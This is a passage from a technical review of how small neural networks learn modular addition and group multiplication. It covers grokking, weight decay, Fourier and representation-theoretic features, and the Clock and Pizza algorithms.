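In the first, the network fits its training pairs and its weights grow quickly. Accuracy on the held-out pairs also reaches about 70%, but through memorisation rather than generalisation. The two inputs share one weight vector, so the network gives the same output for (3, 5) and (5, 3) and gets a held-out pair right whenever it has memorised the mirror image. About 72% of held-out pairs are expected to have their mirror image in the training set (own calculation). The network fails completely on the rest.

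After about 1,000 steps, the network has memorised the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror images (b, a) are also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs has dropped to zero. It memorises those later.

Wang and colleagues describe a related effect in networks trained with some random labels. At first, the loss falls faster on the randomly labelled pairs than on the correct ones. Early in training, two pairs reinforce each other if they share both an input and a label. No two pairs in a correct addition table share both, because each answer occurs only once in every row and column. On a full table with a tenth of the labels random, a randomly labelled pair has on average 1.8 more such partners than a correctly labelled one (own calculation from their formula), so it gets more of this reinforcement.

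When memorising ends, at about step 2,200, the network already has most of the structure of the final solution. Each neuron has a leading frequency and roughly aligned phases, but weaker frequencies remain. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. It resembles the outcome of the race on the full table, except that the missing pairs disturb it.

In the second stage, the loss gradient continues to strengthen the leading frequency while weight decay removes the weaker ones, and the loss on the held-out pairs drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay affects the weights more than the loss gradient does. The weights shrink, and the accuracy on held-out pairs rises slowly towards 100%.

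He and colleagues infer the role of weight decay from the timing of these curves, and they prove nothing about the stages. Their full-table runs produced nearly pure cosines without weight decay, so the weaker frequencies that need removing here are probably an effect of the missing pairs.

### How weight decay keeps the hidden layer learning

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proposes that two-layer networks trained on squared error learn in three stages, and it gives weight decay another role. In the first stage, the hidden layer hardly changes, and the output weights learn to fit the training labels from its random features.

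Without weight decay, a wide network can fit the labels exactly in this way. The error is then zero, so the hidden layer receives no gradient and learning stops. With weight decay, the output weights stay slightly too small, and an error roughly proportional to the decay coefficient remains. This error depends on the task and increases a neuron's activation on a training pair if the neuron is already active on other pairs with the same answer, such as (3, 5) and (4, 4) at p = 7.

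In the second stage, this signal changes each hidden neuron independently of the others. Each change increases an energy function that is large when the neuron's total activation differs strongly from one answer to another. For quadratic neurons with input weights of fixed length, trained on the full table with an odd modulus, Tian proves that every local maximum of the energy has a single frequency. For given input weights, the energy is proportional to the square of the largest average margin that output weights of a fixed length could produce (own calculation).

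Missing pairs change the shape of this function. On the full table, a neuron that responds to only one value of the first input has zero energy, because that value's row contains every answer once. On 40% of the table, the row lacks some answers, and the neuron's energy is about 0.12p, compared with 0.04p for a single-frequency neuron (own calculation). The cosines are then no longer the highest points, although a neuron can still end up at one if it is a local maximum. According to Tian, the maxima that generalise remain in place if there are enough training pairs, but too few pairs lead to maxima that don't generalise.

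In the third stage, the neurons have learned enough to affect one another. Similar neurons push each other apart, and the remaining error directs learning towards features the network still lacks.

Tian tested the role of weight decay with 2,048 neurons at p = 71, trained on 40% of the pairs and averaged over 15 random starts. With a coefficient of 0.0002, the output weights changed first, the hidden weights changed later, and the network grokked. Without weight decay it didn't. Other experiments give a mixed picture of whether decay is necessary:

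| Experiment | Share of the table | With suitable weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, p = 97 | 40% | sudden generalisation | gradual generalisation in the end |
| Tian, p = 71 | 40% | sudden generalisation | none |
| Wang and colleagues, p = 113, a tenth of labels random | 80% | generalisation | none |

The loss function may explain part of the disagreement. Squared error can reach zero, at which point the weights stop changing, but cross-entropy never does, so the weights keep moving extremely slowly towards a larger margin. Wang and colleagues also used cross-entropy, so their network might have needed much longer training, or the random labels might have prevented it from generalising (own inference).

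The waves appear later in Tian's account than in the run of He and colleagues. Tian describes hidden features that are still close to random when the network has memorised its training pairs, whereas He and colleagues could already see the leading frequencies by that point. The two set-ups differ in modulus, width, loss and the share of the table used for training, and experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the size of the starting weights also matters.

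A network does not always seem to need to memorise before it learns features. Tian argues that it does, because the hidden layer otherwise receives only noise. But by his own analysis, the hidden layer receives a useful signal from the first steps if the output weights start at zero. Starting them at zero also sped up feature learning in his experiments at p = 41, 89 and 127.

### Grokking without a neural network

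The limit on kernel methods applies only if the kernel stays fixed. In 2024, Mallinar and colleagues let the kernel change. Their models don't use backpropagation, the method that computes gradients for a neural network's weights, so He and colleagues cite the work as a different approach to grokking.

The procedure alternates between fitting a kernel machine to the training pairs and computing the average gradient outer product, a matrix that measures which input directions most affect the fitted function. Each entry of the matrix is the product of the function's slopes with respect to two input entries, averaged over the training examples. The next fit uses this matrix to stretch the important directions and shrink the others before comparing inputs. Mallinar and colleagues found that kernel machines trained this way also grok and that they learn circulant features.

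The result is consistent with the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues, which doesn't cover kernels that depend on the training data, and it supports their view that fixed features are the obstacle. It also weakens any claim that Fourier structure requires gradient descent on a network's weights. A kernel machine has no hidden neurons in which frequencies could compete, and it has no layers of weights whose product favors a single frequency, as in the margin theorem.

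The circulant features in the kernel result suggest that the symmetry of the task can lead quite different learners to the Fourier basis, provided that they can change their features. But the result can't explain why each neuron in a network learns a single frequency, because waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix, whether the matrix has one strong frequency or all of them at equal strength. The explanations based on gradient descent and on the margin are still needed for that.

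## Whether the explanation holds for other finite groups

If group structure produces the cosine weights, networks trained to combine the elements of another finite group should learn that group's irreducible representations. Researchers have tested this mainly on permutation groups, where the order of the two inputs matters. The weights settle into single representations there, but two teams that studied the same kind of network disagreed about the algorithm it runs.

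### From waves to matrices

The group S3 consists of the six permutations of three objects. The product ab means applying b and then a, and the order can change the result. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then moving the first letter to the end gives ACB, but doing these in the opposite order gives CBA.

Multiplying ordinary numbers ignores order, so numbers alone can't represent S3 fully. Only two representations of S3 use numbers. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything, and the sign assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. For the remaining representation, place the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes the movement:

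| Permutation | Sign | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rotation by 120° | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| rotation by 240° | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| first reflection | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| second reflection | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| third reflection | −1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

Each column is a list of six numbers, just as a wave is a list of p numbers. The five columns and the constant list form an orthogonal basis, so any weight vector over S3 is a weighted sum of these six lists. In general, each irreducible representation by d × d matrices gives d² basis vectors, and together they give as many as the group has elements. For S3, that is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

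The four matrix columns form one block. Under the rotations alone, the block would split into complex waves, but a reflection swaps those waves, so the block doesn't split under the full group.

For other groups, the character corresponds to the wave that peaks at the right answer. It is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹. When c = ab, this product is the d × d identity matrix, whose trace is d, the largest possible value. For the rotation matrices of the cyclic group, the trace is the wave itself, 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For the 2 × 2 matrices of S3, the trace is 2 at the right answer, −1 at the two wrong answers with the same sign as the right one, and 0 at the other three. Adding twice this trace to the character of the sign gives 5 at the right answer and −1 at every wrong one (own calculation).

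### The margin theorem for permutation groups

Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues extends their margin result to groups whose irreducible representations are all real. This includes every permutation group but no cyclic group with more than two elements, which is why modular addition needs its own theorem. Let |G| be the number of group elements, and let the sums run over the dimensions d of the nontrivial representations. If a quadratic network has at least 2 · Σ d³ neurons and the group meets a condition on its characters, the largest margin at L2,3 norm 1 is

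2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5).

In any network with this margin, each neuron's weights lie in a single representation, and every nontrivial representation appears in at least one neuron. The required width comes from writing the trace as a sum of d³ products of three matrix entries, one each for a, b and c. Two neurons with flipped signs compute each product, as they do for cosines.

| Group | Elements | Nontrivial dimensions | Neurons required | Neurons in the experiment | Largest margin (own calculation) |
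|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 1, 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.024 |
| S4 | 24 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 126 | 200 | 0.0021 |
| S5 | 120 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 0.00013 |

The condition on characters has no counterpart in modular addition, where all frequencies are equally good. The representations of a permutation group, which correspond to frequencies, differ in how much they can contribute to the margin. A neuron's largest contribution is proportional to 1/√d, so if the class-weighted margin counts all wrong answers equally, the best neuron uses only the sign. But a network that uses only the sign can't distinguish one even permutation from another.

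The proof therefore gives some wrong answers more weight than others, so that all the representations tie. For S3, two of the five wrong answers have the same sign as the right answer, so the sign can't rule them out. Each of these gets a weight of 0.27, and each of the other three gets 0.15 (own calculation).

These weights can't be negative, and the condition guarantees that they are positive. It requires the sum of d^1.5 times the character to be negative for every type of permutation other than the identity. S5 narrowly meets this condition, with a sum of −0.30 for the permutations that move all five objects in one cycle. For S6, the sum for five-object cycles is +11, so the theorem doesn't apply (own calculation).

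When the condition fails, Morwani and colleagues look for a subset of the representations and an equally large subset of the types of wrong answer. They solve one set of linear equations for the weights on wrong answers and another for the sizes of the neurons. If none of the solutions are negative and no omitted representation or wrong answer does better, the result is a maximum-margin network. Each neuron still has one representation, but the network omits some representations, and only some of the wrong answers tie for the second-highest output. Morwani and colleagues don't show that every group has such a subset.

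They trained quadratic networks on all three groups in the table, with a penalty on the L2,3 norm. They used 50,000 steps of gradient descent for S3 and S4, and 75,000 steps on batches of 1,000 pairs for S5. In each case the margin approached the predicted maximum. A neuron's weights started spread over many representations and ended almost entirely in one. Higher-dimensional representations had more neurons, as in the theorem's construction, which for S5 uses two neurons for the sign representation and 432 for the six-dimensional one. Like the quadratic runs on modular addition, these runs did not test ordinary weight decay.

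### What gradient flow does to each neuron

In June 2026, He and colleagues proved a result about training for every finite group, including those with complex representations. They train the quadratic network with separate input weights on the full table in two stages. In the first stage, u, v and w change direction but not length, and a small constant factor multiplies each neuron's output. The logits therefore stay small, and lowering the loss again amounts to raising each neuron's average margin. In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and the factors grow.

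Their Theorem 4.3 concerns the first stage. From random starting weights, each neuron converges with probability 1 to a single nontrivial representation, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. For a real representation R, the final weights have the form

u(a) = y · R(a)x,  v(b) = x · R(b)z,  w(c) = y · R(c)z,

apart from their sizes, where x, y and z are vectors with d entries and the dot is the ordinary dot product. The two inputs share the vector x, and the output weights contain the other two vectors.

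These formulas give three cosines when applied to the rotation matrices of the cyclic group. Their phases are the angles from y to x, from x to z and from y to z, so the third phase is the sum of the first two (own calculation). Phase alignment is therefore the cyclic case of a rule for all finite groups.

He and colleagues call this form rank-one alignment. In a six-dimensional representation, it reduces the number of independent coefficients in a weight vector from 36 to 11 (own calculation). They present the structure as new, but it already follows from the proof of Theorem 9, whose inequalities become equalities only for rank-one coefficients. Splitting a neuron's weights between two rank-one pieces of the same representation reduces the margin as much as splitting them between two frequencies, and for the same reason (own calculation).

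The proof treats the first stage as a climb on an energy function proportional to the neuron's average margin, and classifies every point where the climb could stop. Some of these points can be reached only from starting weights that satisfy exact equalities, which random weights satisfy with probability zero. The others, apart from the rank-one neurons, are saddle points with at least one direction that leads further up. These saddles include neurons that mix two representations evenly, and He and colleagues prove that the climb has zero probability of ending at a saddle.

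This fills a gap for modular addition, where the earlier theorems assumed that each neuron starts with one frequency or other special weights. However, the convergence is exact only for the simplified loss. The true loss gives nearly the same path for a limited time, with an error that shrinks with the constant factor. As in the cyclic case, ordinary training may leave this early stage before a neuron becomes pure.

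The result for all groups also says nothing about which representation a neuron learns or whether the neurons together solve the task. He and colleagues prove more for commutative groups that have no self-conjugate representations apart from the trivial one, which means groups with an odd number of elements:

| Question | Every finite group | Commutative groups of odd size |
|---|---|---|
| Does each neuron converge to one representation? | proved for the simplified loss | proved for the simplified loss |
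| Which representations do neurons learn? | only experiments | proved: all nontrivial ones equally often |
| Do infinitely many trained neurons give every right answer? | only experiments | proved |
| Does the loss then fall to zero in the second stage? | proved if every answer is right | proved |
| How fast do alignment and selection happen? | not proved | proved for special starting weights |

The results specific to commutative groups also assume that both inputs share one weight vector. With this assumption, the trained network has false peaks at the squares of the two inputs, the counterparts of 2a and 2b in modular addition. The speed results treat alignment and selection separately, and in both cases they assume that u and w start with equal amplitudes at each frequency. When the phases start aligned, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude comes to dominate.

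In non-commutative groups, the starting weights appear to bias neurons toward large representations. Pure neurons have higher energy in small representations, but in experiments on S4 the neurons learned the larger ones more often. A d-dimensional representation accounts for d² of the basis vectors, so random weights on S4 have on average 38% of their power in each three-dimensional representation and only 4% in the sign representation (own calculation). He and colleagues suggest that training amplifies this initial difference, but they leave the distribution of learned representations as an open problem.

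The experiments also included a group of 21 elements whose nontrivial representations are all complex, so Theorem 9 doesn't cover it. Each of the 20 neurons shown ended up with one representation and its conjugate. The coefficients approached rank one and the predicted alignment, and the network reached full accuracy.

### Matrix multiplication or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, interpreted trained networks as multiplying matrices. In their account, the embeddings map a and b to the matrices R(a) and R(b), the ReLU layer computes R(ab), and the output weights compute the trace of R(ab)R(c)⁻¹. For the cyclic group, this is the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described.

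Their main example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on S5. It used two of the group's six nontrivial irreducible representations, the sign and the standard representation. The standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices come from removing the constant direction from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, which is 4² for the standard representation plus 1 for the sign.

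The standard character at c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. It is 4 at the right answer and 2 at answers that differ from it by one swap. The sign character is 1 at the right answer and -1 at those other answers, so adding half of it widens the gap from 2 to 3 (own calculation). This may be why the standard and sign representations work well together.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the same general algorithm across runs, but the representations they used and the order in which these appeared varied. Each network used only a few representations, much as transformers trained on modular addition use only a few frequencies. This again differs from the maximum-margin solution under the L2,3 norm.

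*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same set-up for S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion. For almost every neuron, the two inputs to the ReLU, u(a) and v(b), each took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset of a subgroup the permutation belonged to. A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under combination, such as those that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets are the equal-sized sets obtained by combining all its members with one fixed permutation. In this example, the cosets sort permutations by where they send object 5 or by which object they bring to place 5, depending on which side the fixed permutation is multiplied on.

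One of their neurons on S5 adds two values, u(a) and v(b), and applies a ReLU to the sum. The value of v(b) depends only on where b sends object 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The value of u(a) depends only on which place a moves to place 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The sum is zero exactly when ab sends object 5 to place 1. The ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs flipped to detect those. With detectors for all 25 pairs of object and place, the network can identify any permutation. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained also had at least two neurons that tracked the permutation's sign.

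Wu and colleagues (2024) later proposed an explanation meant to cover both sets of findings and tested it by proving bounds on the accuracy of trained networks.

The rank-one form shows how much the two accounts overlap. The coset neuron above is a rank-one neuron in the standard representation, with x = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), y pointing to place 1 and z pointing away from object 5. Under the alignment rule, its output weights are lowest for permutations that send object 5 to place 1, so when the neuron fires, it lowers the scores of exactly the answers that its firing rules out.

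The logits can't separate the accounts either. If 25 perfect detectors each lower the answers they rule out in this way, the logit of c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. This is the standard character that Chughtai and colleagues found. The detectors' outputs also contain the entries of the matrix for ab, so finding R(ab) in the hidden layer fits both accounts (own calculations):

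| Observation | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| logits follow the sign and standard characters | explains it | explains it |
| embeddings have rank 17 | explains it | explains it |
| the hidden layer contains R(ab) | explains it | explains it |
| each neuron takes only a few values | doesn't explain it | explains it |

The last row separates them because a rank-one neuron doesn't have to follow cosets. If y points in a general direction instead of to one place, u(a) can take 120 different values on S5, while the neuron still has one representation and perfect alignment. Together, many such neurons can multiply matrices. When their vectors x are spread evenly over all directions, the products u(a)v(b) average to a multiple of y · R(ab)z, because averaging over x replaces the sum inside a matrix product (own calculation).

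Neither the margin theorem nor the June 2026 theorem explains why networks would learn the coset directions rather than others. All directions of x, y and z give a quadratic neuron the same average margin, and random starting weights make all of them equally likely in the first stage of training (own calculation). The cosets that Stander and colleagues found must therefore come from something those theorems leave out, such as the ReLU, weight decay or later training.

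In modular addition, a wave can be constant on the cosets of a subgroup if the modulus isn't prime, so the same feature can fit both a Fourier account and a coset account. At p = 12, for example, the wave of frequency 3 repeats every four residues, so it is constant on the cosets of {0, 4, 8}. A prime modulus removes this ambiguity because the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and a coset account would have to treat every residue separately. But the permutation networks still weaken the inference from a cyclic-group network's Fourier features to its algorithm. Finding that each neuron's weights lie in a single representation shows which functions of a and b the network starts from, but not how it combines them.

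## Two algorithms built from the same cosines: Clock and Pizza

Transformers trained on modular addition can combine the same cosines in two ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer ReLU transformers trained on 80% of the addition table for p = 59. One has standard attention, which computes the weight of each input from the inputs themselves. The other has constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight.

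Both networks learned to place the residues on circles. Each circle comes from a pair of Fourier features with the same frequency k, a quarter turn apart, which put residue a at (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω = 2πk/p. The network with standard attention seemed to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, an algorithm Zhong and colleagues call Clock. The network with constant attention added the coordinates, an algorithm they call Pizza.

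### Clock multiplies the embeddings

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, residue 10 is at 300° and residue 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of residue 1.

A network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it needs products to add their angles:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

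The output weights multiply these two numbers by cos ωc and sin ωc and add the results, which gives candidate c the logit

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues first described the algorithm, which they called Fourier multiplication. In their main transformer, a weighted sum of these waves at the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

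Standard attention can compute the products because it multiplies each input's vector by a weight that itself depends on the inputs. With constant attention the weights are fixed, so the layer can only add the two embeddings.

### Pizza averages the embeddings

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two residues on the circle, which is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

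The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if cos(ω(a − b)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of this cosine, which is 1 when the inputs are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle.

On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies halfway between the centre and the 3, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies halfway between the centre and the 9. Both pairs have the answer 6, since 7 + 11 = 18 = 12 + 6. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The regions closest to each line form two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

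To find the answer, the network has to treat opposite points on a line alike and double the angle. Absolute values do both. Write t for the half-angle ω(a + b)/2. The absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates differ by

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|),

and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The error is never more than 0.17 (own calculation). Since 2t = ω(a + b), this gives the cosine of the full sum, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Using coordinate axes rotated by 45° gives the sine in the same way. The output weights then combine the two as in Clock, so the logit of c is approximately

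|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The Pizza logit differs from the Clock logit only in the factor in front. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two inputs' coordinates is cos(ω(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. The factor therefore comes from adding the embeddings, regardless of any absolute values the network takes afterwards, so they identify Pizza by its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

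### How ReLU neurons double the angle

A trained network uses many more neurons than the four absolute values in this construction. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do in transformers with constant attention at p = 59.

Suppose a neuron's input weights follow cos(ωa + α) for both inputs and its output weights follow cos(ωc + 2α), which is phase alignment. As in the ReLU network described earlier, evenly spread phases cancel the linear half of each ReLU and leave the absolute-value half. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum over neurons becomes an integral:

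∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + α)) cos(ωc + 2α) dα = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

with α running over a full turn. Multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the Pizza logit up to scale. The quadratic neurons with shared input weights discussed earlier give the same wave, but with the square of that distance.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 150 more networks from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In 78 of those 100, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every key frequency. The integral therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all.

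### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

Pizza has trouble when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two residues are exactly opposite, so the factor never reaches zero, but at p = 59 it can be as low as 0.027.

The main frequencies in the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues were 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, the inputs 30 and 4 are almost opposite. The next table shows the Pizza logits for this pair, with equal strength for all three frequencies (own calculation):

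| Candidate c | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **34** | 0.0266 | 0.530 | 0.339 | **0.896** |
| 41 | 0.0265 | −0.328 | 0.063 | −0.238 |
| 54 | 0.0021 | 0.527 | 0.292 | 0.822 |

With frequency 17 alone, the right answer, 34, beats its closest competitor, 41, by only 0.00015, so almost any noise in the weights could reverse their order. The other two frequencies have much larger factors for this pair. With all three, the closest competitor is 54, and the gap is 0.074, about 500 times as large.

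Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in the trained network. When they projected its embeddings onto the plane of a single circle and left the other weights unchanged, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got no answers right for certain values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The network with standard attention got every pair right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

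The Pizza formula also fit the single-circle logits closely, explaining about 99% of their variance for each of the three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Because the two formulas share the same wave, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in exact Pizza logits (own calculation), so the 75% isn't a sign that the network was partly a Clock.

### A weaker circle at twice the frequency

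The constant-attention network had another way to handle opposite inputs. For each of its three main circles, it also had a weaker circle at twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Residues that are nearly opposite at frequency k are almost next to each other at frequency 2k. The network takes the midpoint on this weaker circle, reverses its sign and compares it with the output wave at frequency k. This adds

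−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

to the logit. For the inputs 30 and 4 at frequency 17, the factor in front is 0.999, so the weaker circle supplies the wave almost exactly where the main circle fails (own calculation).

These extra circles contributed little by the end of training, when the network still got 99.7% of pairs right without them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they form early to cover the pairs that the main circles get wrong, and that weight decay later prunes them. This is consistent with an early snapshot of a network with constant attention, taken after 600 passes through the data, in which removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

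The doubled frequency had a larger effect in the networks of Yip and colleagues. In their main network, the Clock formula had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 on the full logits, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula. When they kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99. They traced the difference to small components at frequency 2k in the neurons' input weights. These components pass through the linear half of the ReLU and add the same correction as an accompanying pizza.

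If the correction is half as strong as the main wave, the combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every input pair, whereas the Pizza factor alone varies from nearly 0 to 1 (own calculation). A network can therefore add its embeddings, as Pizza does, and still have logits that look much like Clock's. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, whereas Zhong and colleagues used 2. The lower weight decay may be why the correction remained in Yip and colleagues' networks (own inference).

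### Two measurements that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to classify many networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, affect the logit of a candidate answer c. They compute the gradient of that logit with respect to each embedding, which is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. They take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and average it over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

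In Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In Clock, the embeddings are multiplied together, so the gradient for each depends on the other. For the exact Clock formula, the cosine similarity is cos(ω(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs (own calculation).

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues compute this logit for all p² input pairs and group the pairs by a − b. They take the standard deviation within each group, average it over the groups, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if a − b completely determines the logit and close to 1 if a − b has no effect.

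An exact Pizza scores 0, because its factor depends only on a − b. An exact Clock gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, which makes the ratio 0/0. In practice, a trained Clock has some variation left over, and the score is high if this variation is unrelated to a − b. The two main networks had these values:

| Measurement | Exact Pizza | Constant attention | Exact Clock | Standard attention |
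|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention is close to an exact Pizza on both measurements. The network with standard attention is clearly not a Pizza, but its gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is too far from 0 to be explained by sampling error over 100 random choices (own calculation). Either it departs from the exact Clock, or its logits respond differently from the formula when an embedding moves off the circle.

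When the measurements disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. Later work disputes how much the distinction matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats Clock and Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) find that neither measurement always separates networks with constant attention from those with standard attention.

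### Changing attention, width and depth

Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers that mixed learned attention with constant attention. An attention rate set the mix, from 0 for fully constant attention to 1 for standard attention. In one-layer transformers of width 128 (the length of the network's internal vectors), low attention rates mostly led to Pizza and high ones to Clock.

They also varied the width from 32 to 512. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before Clock replaced Pizza, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line when plotted by attention rate and width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. This explanation fits the boundary, but they didn't test it separately.

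Networks with standard attention don't always learn Clock. At width 1,024 with an attention rate of 1, Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza after several tries, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In a network that ended up as a Clock, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

Zhong and colleagues describe the transition as sharp, but they also call it continuous and suggest that some networks lie between the two algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Their boundary lines don't show how wide this middle region is. The lines come from logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of belonging to a class changes with the settings. For distance irrelevance, the regression uses a cut-off of 0.6, although they give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock. A network that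 scores 0.5 is therefore a Pizza by the regression and a Clock by the typical ranges.

Many networks run several copies of an algorithm in parallel, one for each circle. Zhong and colleagues traced these copies in the weights of a simpler network with an extra linear layer and no attention. Most of its hidden neurons served only one circle, so the copies hardly interfered. One circle used 44 neurons, whose combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle.

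These results cover only a minority of the trained networks. For the main plots, Zhong and colleagues kept networks that got every held-out pair right and whose embeddings were almost perfectly circular:

| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |

Some of the excluded networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future work. These networks were more common with more layers and also appeared at low attention rates. Pizza still occurred in deeper networks, but so few of these had circular embeddings that there is much less evidence about where the boundary lies.

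The test for circularity may also exclude some networks that use circles. It checks whether each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most follows a single frequency. If two circles have the same size, these directions aren't unique and can mix the two frequencies, so a network with perfect circles can fail the test (own calculation).

Even without attention, the way a network combines its inputs affects what it learns. Zhong and colleagues trained small ReLU networks that either added the two embeddings or concatenated them, which lets each input have its own weights. The concatenating networks had much higher distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular. Using a separate embedding table for each input made little difference if the network still added the embeddings.

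## Why the theory does not say which algorithm a transformer learns

Clock and Pizza start from the same cosine embeddings, so explaining the cosines doesn't explain which algorithm a transformer learns. The shift symmetry accounts for the cosines. The margin theorem and the analyses of early training give each neuron one frequency and an output phase of α + β, the sum of its two input phases, but they don't fix the difference α − β in an individual neuron. In quadratic networks, the spread of this difference across neurons determines whether the logits look like those of a Clock or a Pizza.

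### Theorems about networks without attention

The margin theorem and the main results on early training apply to two-layer networks without attention. Zhong and colleagues got transformers to learn the Clock algorithm instead of the Pizza algorithm mainly by strengthening attention, so the theorems omit the component that most affected which algorithm those transformers learned.

Li and colleagues come closest to covering transformers, but for transformers they have only the experiments described earlier, not a theorem. The cosine waves in the attention matrices suggest that attention depends on the inputs through waves, as it does in a Clock, but they don't show how the rest of the network combines those waves. The experiments also used at least three inputs, while Clock and Pizza are algorithms for two. Li and colleagues say it remains hard to explain in theory how transformers do modular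 addition.

### Separate and tied input weights

A quadratic network without attention can produce either kind of logits from the same cosines. Take N neurons of frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p and

u(a) = A cos(ωa + α), v(b) = A cos(ωb + β), w(c) = B cos(ωc + α + β).

The amplitudes A and B are the same in every neuron, but the phases vary. Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives a product term and two squared terms. After multiplication by w(c), the product term becomes

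½A²B · [cos(ω(a+b−c)) + cos(ω(a+b+c) + 2α + 2β) + cos(ω(a−b+c) + 2α) + cos(ω(a−b−c) − 2β)],

and the square of u(a) becomes

½A²B · [cos(ωc + α + β) + ½cos(ω(2a−c) + α − β) + ½cos(ω(2a+c) + 3α + β)].

The square of v(b) gives the same terms with the inputs and phases exchanged.

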